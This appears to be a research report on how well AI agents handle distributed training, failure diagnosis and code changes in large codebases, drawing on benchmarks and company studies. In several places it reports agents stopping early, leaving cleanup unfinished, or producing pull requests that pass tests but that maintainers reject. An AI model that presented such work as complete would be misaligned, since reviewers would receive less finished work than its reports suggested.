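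Some of the skills should transfer to larger runs. The software supplied with the task did not fully support the new GPUs, and five agents patched its compiler. Their programs ran at 795 to 923 trillion operations per second on each GPU, compared with 307 to 513 for the five that did not. Such work helps a developer at any scale, because every GPU in a large run executes the same kernels. Opus 5.5 also measured the hardware's speed before choosing a model size, and tied its training schedule to elapsed time so that it would finish by the deadline. Beating a published recipe on four GPUs is therefore good evidence that an agent can train efficiently within a node, but weak evidence that it can coordinate thousands of GPUs.

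### Work that spans several nodes

The cluster task is the only one in Singularity-Bench that uses more than one node, and it involves no training. The agent has to keep 28 models available on 16 GPUs by deciding which models stay in memory, which GPUs they use and where each request goes. The score is the share of requests that met their speed targets multiplied by the share of requests completed, averaged across models.

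Opus 5.5 found that models on the same GPU could slow each other down tenfold, and made them take turns. GPT-6.1 Sol found a similar effect but let four of the largest models share one slot that spanned all 16 GPUs. Loading one of them took between 145 and 300 seconds, and none of the requests for these four models met their speed targets. Sol had tuned its system mainly on sample traffic in which the four models received 12% of requests, and never looked at another available sample in which they received 29%.

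*RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents on larger deployments, with up to 32 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips). Of its 20 tasks, 16 are about inference and only four are about training. The agent starts from a working system based on an official recipe. It has eight hours to make the system faster and may change any part of the software.

A faster system counts only if it passes a quality check. Language models have to answer test questions about as well as before, and video models have to produce nearly the same frames. In most of the training tasks, the evaluators replay fixed data and compare every update with the original system's. The loss must stay within 2% of the original, and the overall size of the gradient within 15%.

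Seven agents produced 130 results, of which 66.2% were more than 1.10 times as fast as the baseline. GPT-6 Astra exceeded that speedup on 16 of the 20 tasks, with a median speed of 1.33 times the baseline. Wu and colleagues also estimated the maximum speed the hardware could theoretically reach on each task. On the four multi-node inference tasks, the official recipes reached only 2% to 30% of that maximum.

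One of these tasks is to serve Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on four nodes of eight GPUs. The baseline used tensor parallelism across all 32 GPUs, so partial results had to cross between nodes in every layer. GPT-6 Astra and another agent, Seed Evolving, kept tensor parallelism within each node and linked the nodes as a four-stage pipeline, so data crossed between nodes only between stages. The test sends one request at a time, so only one node works on each token at any moment while the other three wait. The new layout is worthwhile only if it saves more time on communication than it loses in waiting.

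### Turning local gains into faster systems

Reviewers examined each submission to RSIBench-Infra and recorded what the agent had changed. Some kinds of change accompanied success far more often than others:

| Change | Submissions | Above 1.10 times the baseline speed |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised kernels for multiplying matrices | 15 | 100% |
| Guessing tokens ahead | 23 | 96% |
| New parallel layout | 17 | 88% |
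| Merging several operations into one | 20 | 75% |
| Faster or overlapping communication | 9 | 44% |
| Different division of training batches | 7 | 14% |

Many submissions combined several changes, so the table does not isolate the effect of each one. It suggests that agents sped up computation more reliably than communication, though nine submissions is a small sample.

In 19 submissions, the reviewers found at least one real optimisation, but the whole system ran at most 1.10 times as fast as the baseline. Overlap and shifting bottlenecks could explain this, but the researchers did not trace the cause in each case. Seven other submissions ran more than 1.10 times as fast as the baseline, although the reviewers found no new optimisation in them. The 66.2% figure therefore probably overstates the agents' success slightly.

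Four submissions could not be started, all on tasks that span two nodes. They make up 13% of the 30 results that six agents produced on multi-node tasks, and none of the 100 single-node results failed this way. Three of the four were on one task that used Huawei's Ascend chips, so unfamiliar hardware may have caused more trouble than the second node. Opus 5.5 has no multi-node results because a safety filter blocked ten of its tasks, including all five that use multiple nodes.

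Four more submissions failed the quality check. Three of them were for training, which accounted for only 26 of the 130 results. One agent made fine-tuning 1.25 times as fast but failed the check and scored zero. As with DeepSeek's unstable connections, the finished model's scores alone might not reveal such an error.

Agents also stopped early. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 used less than half of their eight hours on average, and another benchmark suggests that they could have gained by continuing. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao et al., 2026) gave six models 12 or 24 hours for each of 25 infrastructure tasks and prompted agents to continue if they tried to finish early. In 135 of 150 runs, the best score improved in the second half. The median of these gains was about 3%, but 33 runs gained more than 10%.

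Only one of the 25 tasks used eight GPUs, and most used one or two. In the eight-GPU task, the agent had to speed up a mixture-of-experts layer by overlapping communication with computation, and the slowest GPU determined the score. GPT-6 Astra first stopped at 219 trillion operations per second on each GPU, but reached 235 after a prompt to continue.

Hu and colleagues also compared one long run with four short ones that used the same total GPU time. The best of the four short runs scored slightly higher than the long run on single operations such as kernels, but only 77% as high on complete training or serving systems. RE-Bench's agents had done best with many short attempts, but on whole systems agents evidently benefit from building on their earlier work. The comparison covers only two models and six tasks.

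Careless measurement can also hide a local gain. In one run, Alibaba's Qwen tried to compare 20 versions of a kernel, but every trial used the same stored copy. It later found the mistake and repeated the comparison.

*Φ-Bench* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes better practice by Claude Opus 5. When one of its changes seemed to slow training, Opus 5 worked out that the edit had forced the software to recompile. It repeated the test under equal conditions and kept the change, which improved the model. Opus 5 had the highest overall score on the benchmark's 85 tasks, at 36.5%. On tasks about speed, an agent earns credit only by beating the reference solution, so this score is not a pass rate.

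All eight models that Ding and colleagues tested did worse at adding features across several files than at writing single kernels. Opus 5 scored 22% on the multi-file features and 37% on the kernels. Every task ran on one GPU, so the benchmark did not measure distributed work itself. But changing how a model is distributed often requires engineers to edit several connected parts of a codebase, and this result suggests that agents would do worse at this than at writing kernels, which they do very well.

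### Where the evidence stops

Agents have now been tested on distributed work. They have built engines that divide a model among GPUs, changed parallel layouts across nodes and managed a small cluster. In these four benchmarks, the largest serving task uses 32 accelerators and the largest training task uses 16 GPUs. The 16-GPU task trains a model with 8 billion parameters, and the same GPUs also have to run a larger model that scores its output. No task pre-trains a model from scratch on more than four GPUs.

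The limit matters less for serving than for training. A developer can serve more users by running more copies of a model, each on its own group of chips, so building a serving engine for 32 accelerators is realistic frontier work. Better engines also speed up post-training, since reinforcement learning requires the model to generate many answers.

Pre-training does not divide into independent copies in this way. A run on 10,000 GPUs is a single job, 2,500 times as large as the pre-training task in Singularity-Bench. The critics' objection therefore still holds for large training runs. No agent in these benchmarks had to choose a parallel layout for thousands of GPUs.

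## Diagnosing failures in large training runs

On thousands of GPUs, something breaks every few hours, and most of the cluster may sit idle until engineers find the fault or work around it. The main kinds of failure are these:

| Failure | What engineers see | How they look for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Dead GPU or server | The job stops, usually with an error message | Read the error and check the machine's health |
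| Slow GPU | The whole run slows down | Find the GPU that is always last to join an exchange of results |
| Network fault | The job hangs, or stops with a general timeout | List the exchanges that never finished and test the connections |
| Silent data corruption | Wrong numbers, with no error message | Repeat one calculation on every machine and compare the answers |
| Sudden rise in loss or numerical instability | The loss jumps or becomes NaN ("not a number") | Trace extreme values, skip suspicious data, compare different settings |
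| Bug that lowers final quality | Nothing unusual until someone tests the model | Compare each part of the software with a trusted reference |

Dead GPUs are usually the easiest hardware faults to find. Others are harder because one stalled GPU holds up all the rest. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes a job on 8,000 GPUs that kept restarting with a general timeout that didn't identify the faulty machine or the failed operation.

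One symptom can also have several causes. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) classifies a month of incidents in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. Of 26 hangs, 21 came from the infrastructure and five from the engineers' own code. Of 62 illegal memory accesses, 41 came from the code. Slow GPUs can have several causes too. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a study in which slow workers affected 42.5% of training jobs. The main causes were unevenly divided work and software pauses, so replacing the slow machine would often not have helped.

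Silent data corruption is a hardware error that the built-in checks miss, such as a flipped bit. Heat, heavy use and the number of chips make it more likely in large clusters, according to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a case at Meta in which 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, suddenly jumped in value by more than ten million. Engineers traced those parameters to a server and used diagnostic tools to identify it as faulty.

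Numerical instability can come from rounding errors that build up or from a method, such as the Muon optimiser, that becomes unstable only in larger runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's engineers found several numerical problems by training with different parallel layouts and comparing the loss.

Some software bugs don't stop the loss from falling. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 61 problems found by checking the training of five new models at Amazon, 32 of which gave no error and left the loss falling. In one case, the software loaded an OpenAI model with the rows and columns of some matrices swapped. The matrices were square, so swapping them didn't change the shape. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it still fell, and the run passed the check for stable training. In another case, splitting each layer among eight GPUs multiplied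 some gradients by eight. An agent training the same model on one GPU would never encounter this bug.

### How often large runs fail

Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. It attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

time between interruptions = (54 × 24 hours) ÷ 419 ≈ 3.1 hours

GPU-hours per interruption = 3.1 × 16,384 ≈ 51,000

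A 12-hour task on four GPUs uses 48 GPU-hours. At Meta's rate, it would meet such a failure about once in a thousand attempts.

Salpekar and colleagues give two newer figures from Meta. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and at 100,000 GPUs they put the interval between failures at 18 minutes. With eight GPUs per server, the three rates compare as follows:

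| Cluster | Time between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption | Chance for a 12-hour task on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 3.1 hours | 51,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.6 hours | 83,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 30,000 | 1 in 600 |

The two newer rates differ. At the 32,000-GPU job's rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 50 minutes, rather than every 18. If anything, the last column overstates the chance of a failure, because some interruptions came from network equipment that a test on one machine doesn't use. At any of these rates, a benchmark with a few hundred short runs will probably include no hardware failures, so it can't measure how well agents handle them unless the evaluators inject faults.

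When failures are frequent, restarting the whole cluster after each one also wastes much of the training time. If a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes and each restart takes ten minutes, it spends only 44% of its time training. To reduce this loss, Meta divided the cluster into groups that each train a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts while the others continue, which raises the share of useful time to 80%.

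### A hang, from symptom to repair

In one incident at ByteDance, a training job stopped making progress during a model evaluation. A hung job writes nothing to its logs until the communication software times out, which can take 30 or 60 minutes. ByteDance's monitoring software therefore looks for other signs of a hang, such as ten minutes without network traffic.

The cause could have been a defective GPU, a fault in the software that manages the network switches, or a mistake in the engineers' code for saving and reloading the model. To narrow this down, the system collected a stack trace from every process, showing which functions each one was in the middle of running. Healthy machines doing the same job normally have identical traces. The traces that differed all came from one pipeline of six machines, whose middle stages were stuck passing data to each other. A bug in the shared code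 would probably have stalled other pipelines too.

The system removed all six machines, replaced them with spares that it keeps ready, and restarted training. Engineers then ran stress tests on the removed machines for several days and found that two had defective GPU cores.

The repair came days before the diagnosis and removed four apparently healthy machines. This was worthwhile, because finding the exact cause first would have left a whole cluster idle. A test that credited agents only for naming the root cause would therefore reward the wrong behaviour. The test should also count the GPU time lost while an agent investigates.

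Stack traces don't help when a machine keeps running but calculates wrongly. For these cases, ByteDance replays a reduced version of the job on groups of machines. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered from 0. The first replay divides them into six groups of four consecutive machines, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. The second replay groups them by their remainder after division by six, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups. The replay keeps the job's pattern of computation and communication. An ordinary stress test would change that pattern and might hide the fault.

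### What ordinary software already handles

Most failures in a well-run cluster can be fixed without an agent or an engineer. During the 54 days of Llama 3 training, only three interruptions required significant manual work. Wan and colleagues studied 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs and found that simple measures resolved nearly two-thirds of the failures. Removing a machine flagged by live checks fixed 32.5%, restarting fixed 22.7%, and undoing a recent code change fixed 9.2%. Only 1.2% needed the group replay.

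Simple programs also do well at classifying known faults. In *GPUAlert*, Agarwal and Ekbal (2026) used an ordered list of rules to identify why a job failed. They reproduced twelve kinds of failure on real hardware, and the rules classified them with an F1 of 0.997. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a monitor for rises in loss that restarts training if the loss stays above one threshold for a whole window of steps and also reaches a higher one.

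Meta also has software for diagnosing hangs. It works out which GPUs are waiting for which others, then follows the chain to the ones that all the others are waiting for. Salpekar and colleagues tested it by injecting about 1,500 failures into jobs on hundreds of GPUs, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases, which leaves little room for an agent to do better.

The remaining failures can take days to diagnose. Wen and colleagues cite a study of another production platform on which engineers took an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose a failure escalated to them. At Meta, 37 interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job involved numerical errors or silent corruption. Engineers traced them to seven machines after investigations that lasted from several hours to several days. Agents could save the most time on cases like these.

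### What agents have diagnosed

The best evidence comes from Amazon, where agents run the checks that Wen and colleagues describe and trace the causes of any failures. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash trained normally on eight nodes with short texts but ran out of memory with texts of up to 4,914 tokens. Each GPU in the last pipeline stage had tried to allocate hundreds of gigabytes at once, more than twice what was free.

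The error could have come from the pipeline, communication between nodes, or the length of the texts. The agent ran a single training step with long texts on one node, and the error reappeared within about three minutes, even with different parallelism settings. This ruled out the pipeline and communication between nodes. The agent then found an operation in the model's attention code whose memory use grew faster than the length of the text. A formula derived from the code exactly matched all 16 memory requests in the logs. The search used about half an hour on one node.

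Of 61 such diagnoses, 50 identified the code responsible. Wen and colleagues count problems by root cause, so the total excludes failures that nobody could explain and can't be used to calculate a success rate. A human reviewer also approved the agent's plans and confirmed each problem. Still, the memory case weakens the claim that diagnosis at scale is a separate skill. The failure appeared on 64 GPUs, but much of the work was finding a version small enough to study on eight.

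Controlled tests are smaller. In *When Log Parsing Removes What Matters*, Cui, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the logs of 110 short runs on two GPUs. They had injected a fault into 60 of the runs, either a memory failure or a slow GPU. With raw logs and one example of each kind of run, the model caught 58 of the 60 and raised no false alarms. When a standard tool condensed the logs first, the model missed all 30 memory failures, because the tool had removed the numbers that show which GPU wrote each line.

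The model only had to decide whether something was wrong, not find the cause, and the logs were short enough to read in full. A prompt with the raw logs of one run averaged about 13,800 tokens, excluding the examples. If log length grew in proportion to the number of GPUs, a run on 10,000 GPUs would produce about 69 million tokens, so an agent would have to choose which logs to read.

Repairing a run is harder than noticing a fault. *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Jia et al., 2026) injected 16 kinds of fault into reinforcement-learning runs on eight GPUs. Separate software diagnosed each fault, and an agent using Alibaba's Qwen-Plus then changed the training settings. This made the fault less severe in 46% of cases, but the median case became about 6% worse. The agent helped most often with faults in the model's tools and environment (73% of cases) and least often with unstable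 updates and misassigned credit (27%). Qwen-Plus was not a leading model, so stronger ones might do better. In *AI Training Manager* (2026), a language model adjusted the settings of a small run during training, within fixed limits. This cut the final validation loss by 54% in a test designed to cause overfitting.

Six arXiv searches, covering fault injection, log diagnosis and live monitoring by agents, found no controlled test on a run of thousands of GPUs. The only evidence at that scale comes from developers' own reports. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, the research team used Codex to monitor and debug that model's training run. *ARGUS* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, reports from early experience that agents cut average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to a few minutes, though engineers still had to confirm the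 causes.

These reports do not state how many diagnoses were wrong, and in some cases people supply much of the method. In *Leveraging Agents to Debug NCCL Watchdog Timeouts* (Liu, Wu and Thakore, 2026), an agent follows a structured procedure for communication timeouts, with some direction from engineers. AMD's *Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* describes written instructions that specify which queries agents should run and how to interpret the results. Such agents can make an expert's knowledge available to on-call colleagues, but their success is weak evidence that they can diagnose failures for which nobody has written a procedure.

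### Evidence from cloud operations

The nearest substitute for a large-scale test is *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which covers cloud and server maintenance. It tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 12 tasks, such as restoring a damaged database or recovering a stalled server. None of the tasks involves training a model. The best combination, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, completed 77.8% of its attempts perfectly.

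Agents usually restored the service but often left work unfinished. They passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the repair worked, 80.9% of those on whether it would last, and 38.9% of those on cleanup, although the cleanup checks came from only two tasks. In one task, 13 of the 18 combinations opened a damaged database before saving its log, which can destroy the evidence needed to recover it. Restarting a hung training job carries a similar risk, because the stack traces disappear when the programs stop.

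*SREGym* (2026) tested agents on failures in live cloud systems. The agents found the right cause in 38.1% to 72.6% of cases, and every combination of agent and model did worse when unrelated disturbances were present. Some agents found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it did not fit the disturbance they were investigating. This weakness could matter in a large cluster, where several minor faults may be present at once.

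### Injecting faults into realistic tests

Meta's 1,500 injected failures show that evaluators could create realistic hangs on hundreds of GPUs without a frontier training run. Since ordinary software already solves nearly all of these, a test for agents would need harder cases, such as two simultaneous faults or a code bug that looks like a broken machine. Evaluators could compare agents with engineers who have the same monitoring software and measure how much GPU time each loses.

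However, test designers can inject only the failures they have thought of, and real examples of other failures are scarce. A cluster of more than 16,000 GPUs had only three difficult interruptions in 54 days, and ByteDance had only four NaN incidents in a month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. OpenAI-Proof Q&A, an internal OpenAI test, uses problems that delayed the company's own projects, but any one developer has a limited supply of these.

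The same scarcity leaves agents with few examples to learn from, though that may matter less for software bugs than for hardware faults. At Amazon, 28 of the 61 problems were in parts specific to a new model, where agents are unlikely to have seen the same bug. Agents could still compare the code with a reference and reproduce the failure at a smaller scale. Neither method is reliable for a GPU that occasionally produces a wrong result, because the error may not recur when the agent repeats the calculation.

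## How agents perform in large, mature codebases

After engineers find the cause of a failure, they have to fix it in code that many other people maintain. They usually submit the fix as a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer (someone responsible for the codebase) reviews before merging it into the main version. Leading developers say AI now writes most of their code. Yet in tests on large open-source projects, reviewers have rejected much of what agents wrote, even when it worked.

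### What makes a mature codebase hard

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied work on projects that averaged ten years of age, 1.1 million lines of code and 710 contributors. Developers reported that AI did worse in large, complex projects and did not use important knowledge that experienced contributors took for granted.

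A codebase's size may matter less to an agent than how the relevant code is spread out. Sourcegraph, a company that sells code search, argues that an agent can work efficiently in a huge codebase if everything it needs is in one obvious directory, but may struggle in a much smaller one if a single behaviour depends on several services and repositories (separately stored collections of code).

Other requirements concern future changes to the code more than its current behaviour. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a C++ project in which all warnings were supposed to go through one function. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the others straight to the error output. The program's output was correct, but if someone later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line would go there.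 Under the maintainer's criteria, this was a reason to reject the model's code.

### Pull requests that pass the tests

In August 2025, METR compared test results with manual review of an AI agent's work on 18 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, which has 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, which has 100,000. Maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each one. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic harness and could not see the tests the maintainers had written for their own solutions.

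The agent passed those tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests and judged that none could be merged without further work. They found these defects:

| Defect | 11 pull requests that failed the tests | 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 89% | 75% |
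| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as brittle or wordy code | 64% | 50% |

Every pull request had at least three of the five defects. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair one that had passed the tests, about a third of the 1.3 hours that maintainers took on average to do the work. The reviewers made these rough estimates by comparing the agent's code with the finished human version, and someone without that version would first have to find the defects.

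METR (2026) then ran a larger study in which four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. These addressed issues in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark that scores solutions by tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had already merged, without being told which ones came from AI. They approved only 68% of the human-written ones, so METR divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68, which turns 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI pull requests that passed the tests.

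The agents benefited because the maintainers ignored missing tests, one of the most common defects in 2025. But the agents had only one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer's comments as a human contributor would, which put them at a disadvantage. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The study provides little evidence about large changes because the issues were small, and human solutions changed about 17 lines on average.

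Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI warns that tests from a pull request may be too strict because their author wrote them to check one specific change. METR checked 27 issues for this problem and found one case, and correcting for this error barely changed its results.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, so models were making progress on at least some of the things that tests miss. The study can't show whether approval rates were falling further behind test scores. They rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly, but the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that led the field at their release.

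### Newer models on FrontierCode

FrontierCode, the benchmark that Lu and colleagues introduced, covers much newer models. Cognition, which made the benchmark, sells the coding agent Devin and uses FrontierCode to promote its own coding model in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026).

More than 20 open-source maintainers built the tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. Every task has a list of criteria, including blockers that a maintainer would insist on before merging. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Programs check some criteria, and a language model judges others, such as readability. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original code to confirm that they fail, since a test that passes there has not detected the fault.

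In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the 100 hardest tasks, at 34.3%. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on a revised version. The revision makes the comparison inexact, but the gain is large for four months.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) then introduced a harder set, whose reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. It puts more weight on requirements that an agent has to infer. For example, a request may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug also exists in another, and a thorough agent should fix both. Scores fell for every model:

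| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Opus 5.5 and Astra lost about ten points, and the other models in the table lost 19 to 27. Models with similar scores on the easier version could evidently perform very differently on larger, less fully specified changes. Cognition's own model lost more than half its score, so the new version does not obviously favour it.

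These scores are not a percentage of human performance. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the project merged, often because Cognition's checks found cases the original had overlooked. Many human pull requests would probably fail some blockers too, given that METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the work their projects had already accepted.

### Finding the relevant code

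An agent in a large codebase also has to find the relevant code. *CodeScaleBench* (Jarmak, 2026), a report published by Sourcegraph, tested how much agents benefit from better search. The benchmark has 370 tasks from more than 40 repositories, including Linux and the cluster-management system Kubernetes. An agent using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, attempted each task in two ways. In one, it had all the code on its own machine and ordinary text search, and in the other, it had no local code and had to use Sourcegraph's search tools.

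The agent found 56% of the relevant files with Sourcegraph's search tools and 33% without them, although the two figures cover different numbers of runs. Its average score rose by only 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain was larger, about 0.11, on tasks that involved tracing incidents and security problems across repositories. In one Kubernetes task, the agent with local code ran out of time after nearly two hours, while the agent with the search tools finished in 89 seconds and scored 0.90.

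Good code search helps agents greatly on some tasks but only slightly on average, although Sourcegraph's product page, *CodeScaleBench*, states that agents with it "dramatically outperform" those without it. This suggests that failing to find the right files explains only part of the agents' difficulty, at least for a small model, and that an agent that has found the right code often still has to work out what to do with it.

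### The 2025 slowdown and later evidence

A pull request that needs repairs may still save its author time. Becker and colleagues measured this in METR's early-2025 trial, which recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their projects. The developers listed 246 real issues, which took about two hours each, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The time for each issue included any changes that a reviewer requested. METR then estimated

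change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

after adjusting for differences in difficulty. The result was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had cut it by 20%. Machine-learning and economics experts had predicted cuts of 38% and 39%.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more on prompting, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was greater on issues they knew well. Someone who already knows what to change can often do it faster than they can explain it to a model and check the result.

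METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. This time the estimates pointed to a speed-up:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than measured. The trial lost developers who refused to work without AI, and it also lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had barred AI. METR had also cut the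 pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

Reweighting the data can give only a rough estimate of the effect of these gaps. The forum post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimated speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the assumptions. Its author deliberately chose some of those assumptions to favour a high figure.

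METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes from the second trial that more recent models "cause material acceleration". The 19% slowdown therefore describes the tools of early 2025, not current ones. METR's November 2026 pilot found a further gain between two newer models, but only on a single script, so it does not show how much experts now gain in a million-line codebase with strict reviewers.

### How AI can write most of the code

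The share of code that AI writes measures who produced the text, but not who decided what to build, checked the result or repaired it. If an agent drafts every change and a person rewrites a tenth of each draft before merging it, AI writes 90% of the merged code even though none of its drafts was good enough to merge.

A high share also may not save much time. In METR's August 2025 study, the 15 pull requests needed an average of 42 minutes of repair, compared with 78 minutes for a maintainer to do the original work. That leaves 36 minutes for instructing the agent, waiting for it and finding the defects. Those steps could easily take that long, which is one possible explanation for the slowdown in the trial. Better drafts save more time because people have fewer defects to repair and can trust more of what they read.

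Company data show the same pressure on reviewers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used 300 million work records from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents made programmers more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Review then limits how much the whole process speeds up, as Amdahl's law predicts.

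Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code suggests that the company has loosened this limit. Its staff must be reviewing faster, checking less carefully or leaving part of the review to agents. If agents can review reliably, people have much less left to do, but if people are checking less carefully, some faults will appear later in shared systems.

### From open-source projects to a developer's own code

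Agents may do better on open-source projects than on a developer's private code because they have seen the public code or can look it up. In METR's August 2025 study, the agent sometimes found the human solution on GitHub, and METR excluded those runs. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) notes that OpenAI stopped treating SWE-bench Verified as a measure of frontier coding ability partly because models may have seen the problems or solutions in training (contamination).

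METR's two projects also conduct all their discussions in public. A company's engineers may settle a requirement in a meeting or a private message, where an agent cannot read it. For example, an agent that did not know DeepSeek's rule that training must be repeatable to the last bit might replace the slow, fixed-order addition with a faster standard routine. The model would still train normally, and ordinary tests would pass.

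Familiarity with the code may matter less for programming skill itself. Epoch AI expects the abilities measured by MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs, to carry over to codebases the agents have never seen. That seems plausible for getting a program to behave correctly, but less so for following local conventions, which an agent cannot infer from a program's behaviour.

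A developer can also adapt its codebase and its agents to each other. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* describes instructions that load only when an agent works in a particular directory. A payments team, for example, can attach its own deployment procedure to its code. Teams can also bundle instructions and tools into a package that gives every new engineer the same set-up. Without this, according to the guide, good set-ups can "stay tribal". Writing down conventions this way removes some of the disadvantage agents had in the 2025 trial.

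Better tools can matter more than a better model. Sourcegraph reports that on nine search-heavy tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Sourcegraph's search tools scored 0.698, while the stronger Claude Fable 5 with only local code scored 0.568. The company chose tasks that suit its product, so the result does not apply to coding in general. But a frontier developer has good reason to build similar tools for its own engineers, and could also train models on its code and past reviews.

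Standards also differ within a company. METR points out that many software projects do not need the documentation and test coverage that large open-source projects require. Code for a single experiment may need little of either because nobody will maintain it, but code that controls training on thousands of GPUs needs at least as much care as a popular open-source library. This is another reason to expect agents to be more dependable on small experiments than on the shared systems behind large runs.

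The limited internal evidence suggests that adaptation has not removed the difficulty. OpenAI's models still do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original suite, though vague instructions could explain this just as well as unfamiliar code. Outsiders can't settle the question from METR's assessment of Anthropic because parts of it are redacted. A developer could learn more by repeating METR's blind review on its own code. Its maintainers would judge pull requests from engineers, from agents with the company's internal instructions and tools, and from agents without them.

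## Deciding what to scale when large runs are scarce

A developer that puts the wrong method into a large training run may not find out for weeks, and may have to wait months for another run. Its researchers also have many more promising ideas than large runs to test them in, so they have to choose among them using much smaller trials.

Small-scale experiments can mislead a developer in two ways. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, or make it unstable. The developer may also drop a method early because it looks worse in a small model, and will probably never find out if it would have been better at full size. METR (2026) points out in a note on measuring optimisation ability that the effect of a pre-training method on a frontier model may not be clear until someone has spent millions of dollars on training.

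### Extrapolating from small runs

Scaling laws help because loss tends to fall smoothly as training compute grows. A common form is

loss = *E* + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *C* is the compute relative to the smallest run. *E* is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute a developer spends, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the reducible loss. It starts at *a*, and the exponent *b* sets how fast it falls. On logarithmic axes the reducible loss is a straight line, so researchers can train a ladder of models, each several times as expensive as the last, and extend the line to the size they are planning. DeepSeek's trials of its new connections at 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters were a ladder of this kind.

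In an invented example, method A has a reducible loss of *C*^(−0.05) and method B has 1.2 × *C*^(−0.07):

| Compute relative to the smallest run | Method A | Method B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.200 | 20% higher |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.869 | 9% higher |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.630 | About equal |
| 1,000,000 | 0.501 | 0.456 | 9% lower |

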